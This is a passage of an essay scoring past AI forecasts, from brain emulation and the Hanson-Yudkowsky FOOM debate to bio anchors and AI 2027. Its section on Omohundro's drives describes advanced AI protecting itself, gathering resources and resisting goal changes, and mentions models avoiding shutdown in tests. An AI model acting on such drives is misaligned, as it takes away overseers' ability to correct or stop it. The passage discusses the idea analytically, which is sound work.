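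The roadmap also lists stages on the way to a human emulation, and these can be scored without waiting for 2050.

| Stage | Position in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Simulate a whole organism from general data about its species | Arguably reached: worm models combine nerves, body and surroundings, and reproduce basic behaviours |
| Work out from scans alone how neurons function | Not reached |
| Complete inventory of one nervous system, including its electrical properties | Not reached: wiring diagrams exist, but lack most of the molecular detail |
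| Automatic route from tissue sample to simulation | Partly reached: AI traces the neurons, but people still correct the errors |
| Emulate part of a nervous system from scans | Partly reached: a model based on scans predicts activity in a zebrafish eye-movement circuit |
| Emulate a worm, then an insect or snail that can learn | Not reached |
| Emulate a mouse or rat | Not reached: the largest volume mapped in detail is a cubic millimetre |

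Brain mapping has progressed quickly. The cost of reconstructing one neuron fell from about $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 in recent zebrafish work, and researchers have complete wiring diagrams of adult fruit fly brains. A mouse has very roughly 100 million neurons, so even at $100 each a full map would cost about $10 billion, and mammal neurons are harder to trace. Recording living brains has progressed more slowly. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal at once, and recordings of the worm, which has only 302 neurons, capture about half of them.

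The main forecast can't yet be judged right or wrong, because its condition is unresolved and its deadline is decades away. Cheaper mapping doesn't change that, because Sandberg and Bostrom treated mapping as one of several things that emulation needs. They did not say that a brain would be partly emulated if it were completely mapped but its neurons were poorly understood.

Two of Sandberg and Bostrom's smaller claims can be scored. They thought the field was most likely to be held back by a lack of computing power and of money for large scanning facilities. This was at best half right, since Zanichelli and colleagues report that memory and the links between chips now limit large simulations more than processing speed does, and that the shortage of data on how neurons behave is a more fundamental problem. Sandberg and Bostrom did better when they warned that progress would be hardest to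 forecast in areas with few researchers and no market outside the field, such as inferring a neuron's function from an image, which is still an unsolved problem.

"Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap" reported no obstacle in 2008 to "attempting to emulate an invertebrate organism". This was true but weak, since people can attempt almost anything. A reader who took it to mean that success was near would have been disappointed.

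### One sudden leap or many firms

At the end of 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated online how advanced AI would arrive, and continued in person in 2011. Their exchange fills most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Yudkowsky expected a small team to find a few deep insights and build an AI that could improve itself. The AI would then get far ahead of everyone else within weeks or even hours, which he called "FOOM". Hanson expected many organizations to advance together by accumulating knowledge, computing power and small improvements.

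*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review, extracts predictions from the book and cites the pages. The table lists five claims from each man, with a verdict on each based on the evidence up to December 2026.

| Claim | Evidence by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky: a small team with new insights will build the first AI capable of the leap | The leading developers are large companies with huge budgets | Going against him, not settled |
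| Yudkowsky: AI will depend mostly on algorithms, not lots of hardware | Better algorithms have mattered a great deal, but every leading model also needed vast computing power | Mostly wrong |
| Yudkowsky: Cyc, a hand-built database of facts, does not understand the world and is no route to AI | No leading system is based on it | Right |
| Yudkowsky: an AI that does research like a human will also be able to learn many other jobs | The same general models write software, prove theorems and answer medical questions | Mostly right |
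| Yudkowsky: an AI that can improve itself will leap far ahead of everything else | AI speeds up AI research, but several companies remain close together | Condition partly met, not scored |
| Hanson: progress comes when cheaper hardware lets people use old methods on a larger scale | Developers made neural networks, an old idea, vastly larger | Mostly right |
| Hanson: designs will converge, so improvements will spread between projects | Most leading models use versions of one design, the transformer | Mostly right |
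| Hanson: an AI's abilities will come largely from a vast store of accumulated knowledge | Models learn from much of what people have written, though newer ones also learn from their own attempts at problems | Mostly right |
| Hanson: serious AI projects will want to import Cyc's knowledge | They learn from ordinary text instead | Wrong |
| Hanson: brain emulation is slightly more likely than hand-coded AI to come first | AI is far ahead of emulation | Going against him, not settled |

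Hanson does somewhat better on this list, which was also the review's conclusion in 2023. But the ten rows contain fewer than ten separate outcomes. The two rows about Cyc mostly concern one failure, and the two about hardware mostly concern one trend. The need for so much hardware also helps explain why large companies lead the field, so the row about small teams is not independent of the hardware rows.

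Whether emulation or AI comes first should count for little, because Hanson thought emulation only slightly more likely to do so. Suppose he gave AI a 45% chance of coming first and Yudkowsky gave it 80%. If AI does come first, the likelihood ratio is 0.80 / 0.45, or about 1.8, in Yudkowsky's favour.

The most important claim, about the leap, can't be scored yet. It is conditional on an AI that can improve itself, and although AI systems now write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research, people still choose the goals and direct much of the work. In the debate, Yudkowsky spoke of "some number of years to push the AI up to a critical point", with the enormous gains coming afterwards, so several years of gradual acceleration are compatible with his view. Hanson expected gradual, shared growth, so he would also have predicted what has happened so far,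 which makes it little evidence for either view over the other.

But Yudkowsky's typical scenario was more specific. He described a team working on its insights in a basement, and gave no sign that AI would first become a huge industry. That part already looks wrong, and would still look wrong even if a large company later made a sudden leap.

His later comments on hardware show how an added condition can protect a claim from being proved wrong. He has said recent results needed huge amounts of computing power because of "cognitive limitations of the researchers", not because of a basic fact about computer science. This changes "AI will be mostly about algorithms" to "AI would be mostly about algorithms if researchers were clever enough". The new version may be true, but it would not have helped anyone in 2008 predict what AI companies would spend money on.

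### How fair readers can reach opposite scores

Two people can agree on the facts about one of the debate's claims and still disagree about who was right. Yudkowsky argued that if two AIs learned about apples separately, their thoughts would be "effectively written in a different language", so what one project's AI had learned would be hard to transfer to another's. Hanson expected sharing to become easier as designs converged.

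*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* calls Hanson the clear winner on whether AI developers can build on each other's work, because they borrow each other's methods, adapt language models to handle images, and can even merge two related models by averaging their weights. A commenter awarded the same point to Yudkowsky, because developers mostly train each new system from scratch and reuse almost nothing that earlier systems learned. Others added that averaging works only if the models started from the same weights and shared their early training.

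Both verdicts are reasonable. The review counts shared designs, methods and partly trained models as "cognitive content", while the commenter counts only what finished systems have learned. When the list of predictions is short, this disagreement alone could change the winner.

A list of claims fixed in advance would have separated the two meanings:

- By the end of 2022, most leading AI systems will use the same basic design.
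- By the end of 2022, developers will routinely copy what one model has learned directly into another that was trained separately.

The first came true, which favours Hanson, and the second did not, which favours Yudkowsky. The review and the commenter could probably have agreed on both results.

A fixed list also prevents scorers from choosing claims by how they turned out. The review worked through a single book to avoid this, but it considered only predictions on which strong evidence was already available. That rule leaves out the sudden leap, the main subject of the debate. The list should also fix the weight of each claim, because the review's result ranges from a near tie to a large win for Hanson depending on which topics count most.

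It also guards against faulty memories of what people said. Yudkowsky later recalled citing humans' ability to design cars without a "Car Design Cortex" as a sign that simple AI designs would be good at many things. The reviewer searched the book for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and couldn't find the argument. The table includes a related claim from the book about research, but that claim isn't about how simple the design would be.

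Nobody can now compile a list of claims for 2008 without knowing roughly what happened. The best substitute is to start from the summaries that Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote for the book by 2013, before most of the relevant progress. A person who doesn't follow AI could turn these into dated claims, and both sides could comment on the wording before anyone grades them. If a passage supports two readings, the list should include both. Listing both stops each reader from silently choosing the version that suits them, though it can't make a vague argument precise.

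### Omohundro's drives

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, made a broader conditional claim in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that if an AI is advanced enough and pursues goals, it will tend to protect itself, gather resources and resist changes to its goals, unless its designers counteract this. Such behaviour helps with almost any goal. For example, an AI can do little to achieve its goal once someone has switched it off, so it has a reason to protect itself.

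Present AI systems only partly meet the condition. They can pursue a goal through a long task, but people set most of their goals and the tasks end. Developers also train them to accept correction, so good behaviour may just mean that the designers' countermeasures work. Bad behaviour is ambiguous too, because a model that tries to avoid being shut down in a test may be protecting its goal or imitating the many stories in which machines do this.

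The claim also doesn't specify how advanced an AI has to be. If the drives grow steadily with ability, today's systems should already show some of them, but if they appear only above a threshold, today's systems may provide little evidence. A better test would compare more and less capable models that have had no training against such behaviour. Armstrong and colleagues judged Omohundro's predictions much better as a warning of what could happen than as a statement of what must happen. A single clear case would support the warning, but the stronger claim would be supported only if the drives appeared in nearly every advanced system that lacked countermeasures.

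### Should early misses count against later warnings?

Yudkowsky now thinks that advanced AI is almost certain to kill everyone. This is also a conditional claim, and nobody can score it before someone builds such an AI. Readers who can't judge his arguments for themselves may therefore look at his earlier predictions. Garfinkel (2022), in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, argued that this record should lower the weight people give to his estimate. The argument has four premises:

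- Many people adopt Yudkowsky's view of the risk partly because they trust him, so his record matters.
- He made dramatic predictions that failed. In the 1990s he expected nanotechnology, the engineering of matter atom by atom, to arrive by 2010 and cause human extinction by default. In 2001 he expected his own team to build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010.
- Some of his later claims, including those about a sudden leap, were far more confident than his arguments justified.
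- He has not publicly drawn the right lessons from these mistakes.

Garfinkel concluded that Yudkowsky's estimates deserve no more weight than those of any other smart person who has thought about the subject for a long time.

Some of Yudkowsky's defenders replied that he was about 20 when he made the early predictions and has since disowned them. He tells readers on his website to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person. His age makes these misses less relevant, and the two errors are probably not independent, because both reflect a belief that technology was about to accelerate sharply. But Garfinkel points out that the nanotechnology prediction helped motivate the founding of Yudkowsky's institute, and that it resembles his present view, since both predict that a new technology will soon kill everyone.

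Disowning a prediction also doesn't show that a person now makes better ones. We would need later, dated predictions to judge that, and Yudkowsky has been reluctant to name years. The 2008 debate is the best available substitute. He was in his late twenties by then, and his record in it is mixed.

Another reply was that Garfinkel had chosen the examples selectively. He admitted this, calling them "cherry-picked" and saying that a full review would look better for Yudkowsky. In a later comment he explained that he had used the examples that came to mind first. Such a list shows that Yudkowsky made serious mistakes, but not how often he made them. A critic could write the same list of six errors about someone who made ten major predictions as about someone who made a hundred.

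The six examples also vary widely in quality. Only the two early predictions clearly failed. The claims about the leap have been only partly scored, and two other examples count as errors only if Yudkowsky's critics are right about disputed arguments for AI risk. Garfinkel later said he might drop one of these two. The sixth is a complaint that Yudkowsky hasn't acknowledged his record, which is not a forecast. Garfinkel also conceded that his post did too little to support its main conclusion. Comparing Yudkowsky with other researchers would require collecting each one's major predictions by the same rule.

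Others objected that people should judge Yudkowsky's arguments, not his reliability. That is good advice for anyone with the time and knowledge to follow it, since an author's past mistakes don't weaken a sound argument. But a number such as 99% also reflects personal judgement about steps that the argument leaves uncertain, and the author's record is relevant to that judgement. Garfinkel adds that someone with only ten hours to study a technical risk may sensibly spend much of that time deciding whom to believe.

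One critic of the post said that people who break new ground will have mixed records, and that cautious people often have no failures only because they never made bold claims. This is a good reason to take Yudkowsky's ideas seriously, and he deserves credit for recognizing early that AI would matter. But someone can be the first to see a danger without being good at estimating its size, so the critic's point is not a good reason to adopt his probabilities.

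The size of the probability can matter a lot in practice. Suppose a donor wants to prevent pandemics that could end humanity. If AI has a 50% chance of killing everyone anyway, that halves the value of the donor's work. If the chance is 99.99%, the work matters in only one case in 10,000. A donor could reasonably study Yudkowsky's arguments closely and still not accept his number as a reason to give up on preventing pandemics.

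## Trend and scenario forecasts, scored by their inputs and their pace

Some forecasters calculate when human-level AI will arrive instead of judging the date directly. They estimate how much computing it needs and how fast the supply of computing is growing, then work out when the supply will be large enough. In its fullest form, the calculation looks for the first year in which:

computing per dollar × dollars spent × efficiency of algorithms ≥ computing needed

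A scorer can check everything on the left now, even if the calculated date is decades away. The computing needed for human-level AI will stay uncertain until someone builds it, and perhaps afterwards, because the first version may use far more than necessary.

### Computers to match a brain

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) estimated the computing power needed to match the brain by starting from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina detects about a million edges and movements ten times a second. Robot vision programs used about 100 instructions for each detection, so a computer would need a billion instructions per second to match the retina. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching it would take 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

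Moravec checked this figure against Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its chess chips did the work of about 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, or 1/30 of Moravec's estimate for the brain, and he thought Kasparov could plausibly apply 1/30 of his brainpower to chess. This is a weak check, because 1/3 or 1/300 would have sounded about as plausible. Moravec's estimate had also risen since the 1970s, when, as he recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he counted switching operations in the brain and got only 10¹² per second. Transistor prices were then falling 100-fold every decade, so the higher estimate alone would delay the date by ten years.

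He expected humanlike machines to make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000, and predicted suitable hardware in the 2020s. A $1,000 computer in 1998 executed very roughly a billion instructions per second, so his date required computing per dollar to double every 16 to 22 months. By his account it was then doubling every 12 months, a pace that would have produced the hardware by about 2015, so his forecast allowed for a slowdown.

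Kurzweil's estimates of the brain's computing power were much higher. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He expected a $4,000 computer to reach this in 2019. In *The Singularity Is Near* he used 10¹⁶ and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by about 2020.

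The table compares these forecasts with graphics cards, the cheapest source of large amounts of computing. It uses list prices and speeds for 32-bit arithmetic, adjusts the budgets for inflation, and reserves part of each budget for the rest of the computer.

| Forecast | Calculations per second needed | Hardware within the budget | Calculations per second available | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
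| Kurzweil 1999: $1,000 in 2009 | 10¹² | One Radeon HD 5870 (2009, about $380) | 2.7 × 10¹² | Met |
| Kurzweil 1999: $4,000 in 2019 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | Five RTX 2080 Ti (2018, $999 each) | 6.7 × 10¹³ | 300 times too low |
| Kurzweil 2005: $1,000 in about 2020 | 10¹⁶ | One RTX 3080 (2020, $699) | 3.0 × 10¹³ | 330 times too low |
| Moravec 1998: $1,000 in the 2020s | 10¹⁴ | One RTX 5080 (2025, $999) | 5.6 × 10¹³ | About half, with the decade unfinished |

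The results depend on what counts as a calculation. Neural networks can use less precise numbers, and the RTX 5080 performs about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, which meets Moravec's target. In 4-bit arithmetic it performs about 9 × 10¹⁴, or about one-eleventh of Kurzweil's 10¹⁶. But Moravec measured general-purpose computing, which he distinguished from the specialized work of Deep Blue's chips. A 16-core desktop processor that runs at 5 GHz and completes four instructions per cycle on each core executes about 3 × 10¹¹ instructions per second, about 1/300 of Moravec's target.

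People who praise Moravec's forecast tend to forget that it also covered memory. He estimated that the brain stores about 100 terabytes, at one byte for each connection between neurons, and expected cheap machines to have that much too. Even a computer with 64 gigabytes of ordinary memory in addition to the RTX 5080's 16 would have less than a thousandth of his figure. A scorer should credit him with the processing speed, at least in 16-bit arithmetic, but not with the memory.

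Moravec and Kurzweil forecast similar dates even though their estimates of the brain's computing power differed by a factor of 100 to 200. Kurzweil offset his higher estimate by assuming faster growth in the computing power available at a given price. It had to rise from 10¹² in 2009 to 10¹⁶ around 2020, or more than 13 doublings in 11 years. Their agreement on the date is therefore not evidence that either had the right inputs.

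### From hardware to intelligence

Suppose a reader in 1999 gave cheap brain-scale hardware a 60% chance of arriving by 2029, and gave human-level AI a 30% chance by then if the hardware arrived and no chance otherwise. Their overall probability of human-level AI would be 18%, and they should raise it to 30% once the hardware arrives. A sceptic who agreed about the hardware but gave AI only a 1% chance if it arrived should go from 0.6% to 1%. The hardware's arrival raises both probabilities by the same factor, so it can't be used to judge which of the two understood intelligence better.

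Moravec connected them by arguing that AI performance improves at the pace at which researchers get faster computers. He gave examples such as programs for reading printed text, which became good when ordinary computers reached ten million instructions per second. The growth of AI since 2010 supports the general idea that more computing makes AI more capable, but not his argument that researchers would have to wait for cheap machines. He thought nobody would devote a $20 million computer to imitating one person when so many people were available, but companies now spend far more than that on training a single model.

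He came closer when he described how robots would learn. He expected large computers "at the factory", perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the ones in the robots, to process the training data, and manufacturers to copy the results into every machine. AI companies do much the same. A computer 1,000 times as powerful as Moravec's estimate of the human brain would perform 10¹⁷ calculations per second. At that rate, the roughly 10²³ calculations used to train GPT-3 would take about 12 days.

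Shane Legg's forecast also rested on a hardware prediction, reported by Al Fin, that computers capable of 10¹⁸ calculations per second would be commonplace by 2020. The first supercomputer to reach that speed on the standard 64-bit test was Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, in 2022, and only a few have followed. In 16-bit arithmetic, about 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips reach the same speed, and leading AI companies had many times that number by 2023. Legg's prediction was therefore a few years early for the companies that needed such machines, and wrong in the usual sense of "commonplace".

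We can infer little from this miss about his even odds of human-level AI by 2028. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg (2009) explained that 2025 was his single most likely year and 2028 his average, because the probability he gave to the 2030s raised the average. A hardware delay of two or three years would fit easily within a forecast that broad.

### One wrong input in the biological anchors model

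In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a far more detailed version of this calculation. Cotra's "biological anchors" were several estimates of the computing needed to train human-level AI, most of them based on brains or evolution. The highest was 10⁴⁵ calculations, an estimate of all the computation done by animal brains over evolutionary history. Cotra took a weighted average of the estimates, compared it with the expected growth in computing, and got a median date in the early 2050s.

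*What Happened With Bio Anchors*, Scott Alexander's 2026 review on Astral Codex Ten, checks the growth rates using a 2025 report card by John Crox, who drew on measurements from the research group Epoch AI. Cotra was close on both spending and hardware prices, which is impressive because few people in 2020 expected companies to build such enormous data centres. The model left out the trend towards longer training runs. Its largest error was in algorithmic efficiency, which grew by about 200% a year instead of the forecast 30%.

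A growth rate of 200% means tripling each year, and 30% means multiplying by 1.3. The review says effective computing (physical computing multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. Dividing 3.6 by 1.3 suggests that Cotra expected physical computing to grow about 2.8-fold a year. The review also gives 3.6 as the measured growth in physical computing, so one of the two figures could be a mistake, but the forecast error for algorithms would be the largest either way.

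The effect on the arrival date is easiest to see in a simplified model with constant growth:

years to arrival = log(computing needed / computing now) / log(yearly growth)

Alexander puts the 2020 gap at about twelve orders of magnitude. The table starts from mid-2020 and corrects one input at a time.

| Inputs | Physical computing | Algorithms | Total yearly growth | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
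| As forecast | 2.8× | 1.3× | 3.6× | 2042 |
| Correct physical computing only | 3.6× | 1.3× | 4.7× | 2038 |
| Correct algorithms only | 2.8× | 3.0× | 8.3× | 2033 |
| Correct both | 3.6× | 3.0× | 10.7× | 2032 |

Cotra's own date was later than 2042 because the full model lets growth slow down and uses a wide range for the computing needed. Crox made the same kind of correction to researcher Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to the model, which moved its date from 2043 to 2030.

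Two errors could also have cancelled out. A forecaster who expected physical computing to grow 8.2-fold a year and algorithms 1.3-fold would have got the correct total of 10.7, and so would have predicted the same date as someone with perfect inputs. Both inputs would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.3, in opposite directions. Anyone who scored only the total would have marked the forecast as fully correct, and would then have been surprised when spending slowed or algorithms stalled.

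Cotra based the estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of image recognition. It found that the computing needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had halved about every 16 months, a 68% gain in efficiency each year. Cotra suspected that progress towards human-level AI would be slower than progress on such a narrow, easily measured problem, and so used a slower rate. This adjustment moved the rate in the wrong direction, but it accounts for only part of the error, since without it the simplified model would have given 2038 instead of 2042.

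The 200% figure is uncertain too. Alexander reports that estimates of algorithmic progress vary tenfold between tasks, with slow progress on easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the improvements, and fast progress at the frontier. Effective computing also has no neutral unit. AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, notes that researchers can define it only relative to some measure of ability, by asking how much computing it takes to reach the same level. If algorithms doubled in efficiency each year, the simplified model with correct physical computing would give 2034, and if they improved fivefold each year, it would give 2030. The evidence that Cotra's estimate was too low is much stronger than the evidence for how far off it was.

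Nobody can yet score the estimate of the computing needed. The anchors differed partly in how long a task an AI would have to learn to plan, from seconds to years. Alexander rules out seconds, because existing AI systems already handle tasks that short, and finds years implausible. The most plausible remaining anchor, a human brain with a planning horizon of hours to days, is close to the average of all the anchors, so removing the others barely changes the date the model forecasts. He admits this may have been luck.

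Alexander also notes that the corrected date of 2030 matches current opinion. But current opinion is itself a forecast rather than an outcome, and he helped write one of the best-known forecasts of early arrival. If human-level AI needs a thousand times more computing than the average anchor, the simplified model's corrected date moves only from 2032 to 2035, because computing grows so fast. The model would fail badly, though, if more computing stopped producing more ability.

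The blogger nostalgebraist identified the weak point early, remarking that such an elaborate model might depend on one or two rough guesses, such as the one for algorithmic progress. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, later objected that Cotra had used single values for key rates instead of ranges. The model gave less than a 10% chance of human-level AI by the dates that are now typical, so it was overconfident as well as too slow. With a range for algorithmic progress, it could have kept its median and still given early dates a fair chance.

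Yudkowsky objected for a different reason. He expected researchers to find a new approach that no measure of algorithmic progress could capture. Alexander concludes that nothing so drastic has happened and that progress has stayed fairly smooth and measurable. But Yudkowsky also argued for an earlier date than Cotra's because either the current approach would succeed quickly or someone would find a better one. So far, he looks right about the current approach.

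### How fast reality moves through a forecast

A scenario or a dated sequence of milestones allows another kind of score. Instead of checking each claim as true or false, the scorer asks how far reality has moved along the forecast path:

pace multiplier = time the forecast allowed to reach today's level / time it actually took

A multiplier of 1 means events are on schedule, and 0.5 means they are moving at half the forecast speed. Levermore used a related idea when he stretched the 2016 survey's dates by a factor of 1.5, which corresponds to a multiplier of 0.67.

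The fullest trial of this method is on a recent forecast, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which described in detail how AI might develop from April 2025 until it far surpassed people at the end of 2027. In February 2026 the same group graded its predictions for 2025 (AI Futures Project, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026).

OpenAI's valuation is a simple example. It was $300 billion when the scenario came out, and in the scenario the leading company reaches $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI reached that value in October. The rise actually took about six months instead of the scenario's two and a half or so, which gives a multiplier of 2.5 / 6, or 0.42. The graders' own figure was 0.44, according to a comment one of them left on the blog Second Thoughts.

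If a forecast gives a level for one date, the scorer can draw a straight line to it from the starting level. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the best score was 72% at the start, and the scenario predicted 85% by mid-2025. The actual score was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 percentage points out of the 13 forecast, which gives a multiplier of 0.19. A straight line may be a poor guide for a test like this, because the score has a maximum and the last few points are often harder to gain than the first.

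Averaging the multipliers by category, such as compute, revenue and benchmarks, gives figures between 0.58 and 0.66. AI Futures Project's headline figure is 65%. The 15 individual predictions have a mean multiplier of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. These are higher because seven of the 15 concern compute, where most predictions were roughly on schedule. If all seven had a multiplier of exactly 1, the other eight would average 0.53.

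The graders prefer the category average because they care more about what AI can do than about how much computing power companies have. That is reasonable, since their main uncertainty is how capable AI will be with a given amount of computing power. They would have avoided any suspicion that they chose a convenient result if they had fixed the categories and weights in advance, as with the lists of claims in the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate.

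By July 2026 the group had revised its estimate to about 75%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70–90%, depending on the metrics and the averaging method. This doesn't necessarily mean that progress sped up, because the graders had also changed the list of predictions. They had removed old ones, including the mid-2025 benchmarks, which had a very low multiplier, and the late-2025 compute predictions, and had split one of the remaining items in two.

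The multiplier also depends on having a clear forecast to compare with. METR, an organization that tests AI models, measures the length of coding tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time. Progress on this measure was slightly ahead of the path that the forecasting group's model implied (a multiplier of 1.04), but far behind the path on a graph the group had published, which contained an error (a multiplier of 0.66).

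A wrong starting estimate can also distort the multiplier. The group gave a multiplier of only 0.17 for how much AI speeds up AI research. Its members explained that they had since lowered their estimate for early 2025, while the rate of increase was about what they had expected. Suppose the forecast was a rise from a 1.30-fold to a 1.60-fold speed-up, and the present estimate is 1.35. The multiplier is then 0.05 / 0.30, or 0.17, which puts progress behind schedule. But if the true starting value was 1.05, the actual rise was 0.30, so the multiplier is 1 and progress is on schedule. A scorer should therefore report the error in the starting level separately from the pace of change.

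The group judged that most of the scenario's qualitative predictions were on pace, although it admitted that some were already true when it published them. Other events differed from the scenario. The scenario had the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the group put the real lead at zero to two months, a difference that a pace multiplier can't describe. The scenario also had the Chinese government combine the country's AI projects in mid-2026, which the group thinks has not happened.

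A multiplier below 1 also doesn't prove that the forecasters were too hasty. Kokotajlo and colleagues called 2027 their most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later. The scenario placed a superhuman coder in March 2027, while the median of Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, was 2030. Counting from April 2025, his median implied about 0.37 times the scenario's pace, so progress has on average been faster than he expected.

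### The multiplier on older forecasts

The same method works on the dated claims in Kurzweil's 1999 book. His hardware target for 2019 implies that $1,000 would buy about 5 × 10¹⁵ calculations per second. The table compares one graphics card, in a computer of the stated price, with a curve based on steady exponential growth from his 2009 target to that level.

| Year | Calculations per second | When Kurzweil's curve reaches this | Forecast years / actual years since 1999 | Pace |
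|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 2.7 × 10¹² | 2010 | 11.2 / 10 | 1.1 |
| 2019 | 1.3 × 10¹³ | 2012 | 13.0 / 20 | 0.65 |
| 2025 | 5.6 × 10¹³ | 2013 | 14.7 / 26 | 0.57 |

The pace varied. Someone who computed the multiplier in 2009 would have concluded that the later hardware dates were slightly too cautious, and that conclusion would have proved badly wrong ten years later. Counting 4-bit calculations raises the last figure to 0.69, which is still below the 2009 pace.

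Progress toward the book's other forecasts varied in pace. Relationships with automated personalities came three or four years after the forecast date of 2019, a pace of about 0.85. Life expectancy in the United States rose by only 2.2 years between 1999 and 2019, against a forecast rise of more than 23, a pace of 0.09. The book forecast that a machine would pass the Turing test 30 years after publication. Dividing those 30 years by each pace moves the date to about 2034 at the pace of automated personalities, 2045 at the 2019 pace of hardware, and the 24th century at the pace of life expectancy.

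Hardware progress turned out to be a poor way to judge Kurzweil's date for the Turing test. Computing per dollar is far behind his curve, yet Metaculus forecasters think a computer will probably pass the test by his date. He was too optimistic about how much computing $1,000 would buy, but companies spent far more than that on training, and they needed less computing than he thought, or used it better. If he wins his bet, these errors will have roughly cancelled out, as in the invented example of the 8.2-fold growth in computing.

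The same method applies to Legg's forecast, though its only intermediate milestone is the "proto-AGI" he expected within eight years of the end of 2011. He expected it to learn basic vision, hearing, movement and language and to solve simple new problems. DeepMind's Gato came fairly close in May 2022. A single network captioned images, held conversations, played video games and controlled a robot arm, but it did not process sound. If Gato counts, the milestone took 10.4 years instead of 8, which gives a pace of 0.77 and moves Legg's date from 2028 to about 2033. A stricter scorer who waits for a system with all the abilities Legg described would get a slower pace and a later date.

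Legg has also separated two meanings of human-level AI. According to The Decoder, he expects "full AGI", which includes exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years after a minimal version, which he gives a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. If he had the full version in mind in 2011, his date has moved to between 2031 and 2034. That range includes the stretched date of 2033, but one doubtful milestone is too little evidence to conclude much from the match.

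### When the speed itself changes

To project a scenario's later dates, the scorer divides the time from publication to each date by the pace multiplier. *AI 2027* placed the rise from automated coding to superintelligence in 2027, from 21 to 33 months after publication. At a pace of 0.65, these become 32 and 51 months, or December 2027 and July 2029. AI Futures Project got the same result, then moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because it expected growth in computing and research staff to slow. According to its August update, an AI able to replace a company's software engineers would arrive in mid-2027 at a pace of 0.75 and in early 2028 at a pace of 0.60.

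Those projections assume that the rest of the scenario will run at the same speed as the part already over. That is doubtful, because the causes of progress change partway through. One reader commented on Second Thoughts that *AI 2027* is two stories, with fairly normal progress until early 2027 and then a sudden leap, and that the first doesn't imply the second. Progress in 2025 depended mostly on human researchers and new data centres, whereas the leap depends on AI doing the research. A multiplier from the first part is evidence about the second only to the extent that the same causes drive both.

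The constant-speed assumption failed within three months of the August update. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026. Even their most aggressive model in August had given this a less than 4% chance.

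The scenario reached that level five months later, around April 2027. Real progress took 19 months to get there, compared with 24 in the scenario, so the pace on this measure is about 1.26. In February the group had calculated a pace of 0.17 for its estimate of AI's contribution to research. That measure covers software research rather than overall progress, and the figure was low mainly because of its starting point. METR's estimate is also rough. METR would not have been surprised by any acceleration between 1.3-fold and 3-fold, and at the low end the scenario would probably be ahead of reality again.

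Still, the group changed its forecast sharply. Everyone who wrote the update now expects an AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. In August, a year and a half of progress had seemed fairly summarized as 75% of the scenario's pace, but that average hid the item that mattered most for later progress.

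## Whether early accuracy should earn a forecaster more weight

*AI 2027* shows that a record of a year or two can be a poor guide even to the next few months. The older forecasts can't show how common this is, because the forecasters answered different questions. Kurzweil mostly gave dates for consumer technology, Brooks for taxis and rockets, and the survey respondents for single tasks, so a forecaster may have scored better only because the questions were easier. Tournaments since 2022 have put the same questions to many people at once, and some of those people also gave forecasts for the end of the century.

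### A tournament with the same questions for everyone

In the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, 169 people forecast threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were superforecasters, and others were specialists in one of the subjects. Although participants had four months of discussion and an incentive to share their best arguments, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group changed the other's views much. The specialists remained more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run.

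By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The table shows the probabilities each group had given to four AI results that later occurred, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Specialists | Specialists / superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
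| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

Both groups expected too little, and the superforecasters expected less than the specialists every time.

The Olympiad result probably makes both groups look slightly worse than they were. Participants forecast the year AI would first win gold, so the question could resolve by 2025 only if AI had won by then. This is the selection effect that Lehmann demonstrated. Without the Olympiad, the averages are 12% and 30%, so the specialists still did better.

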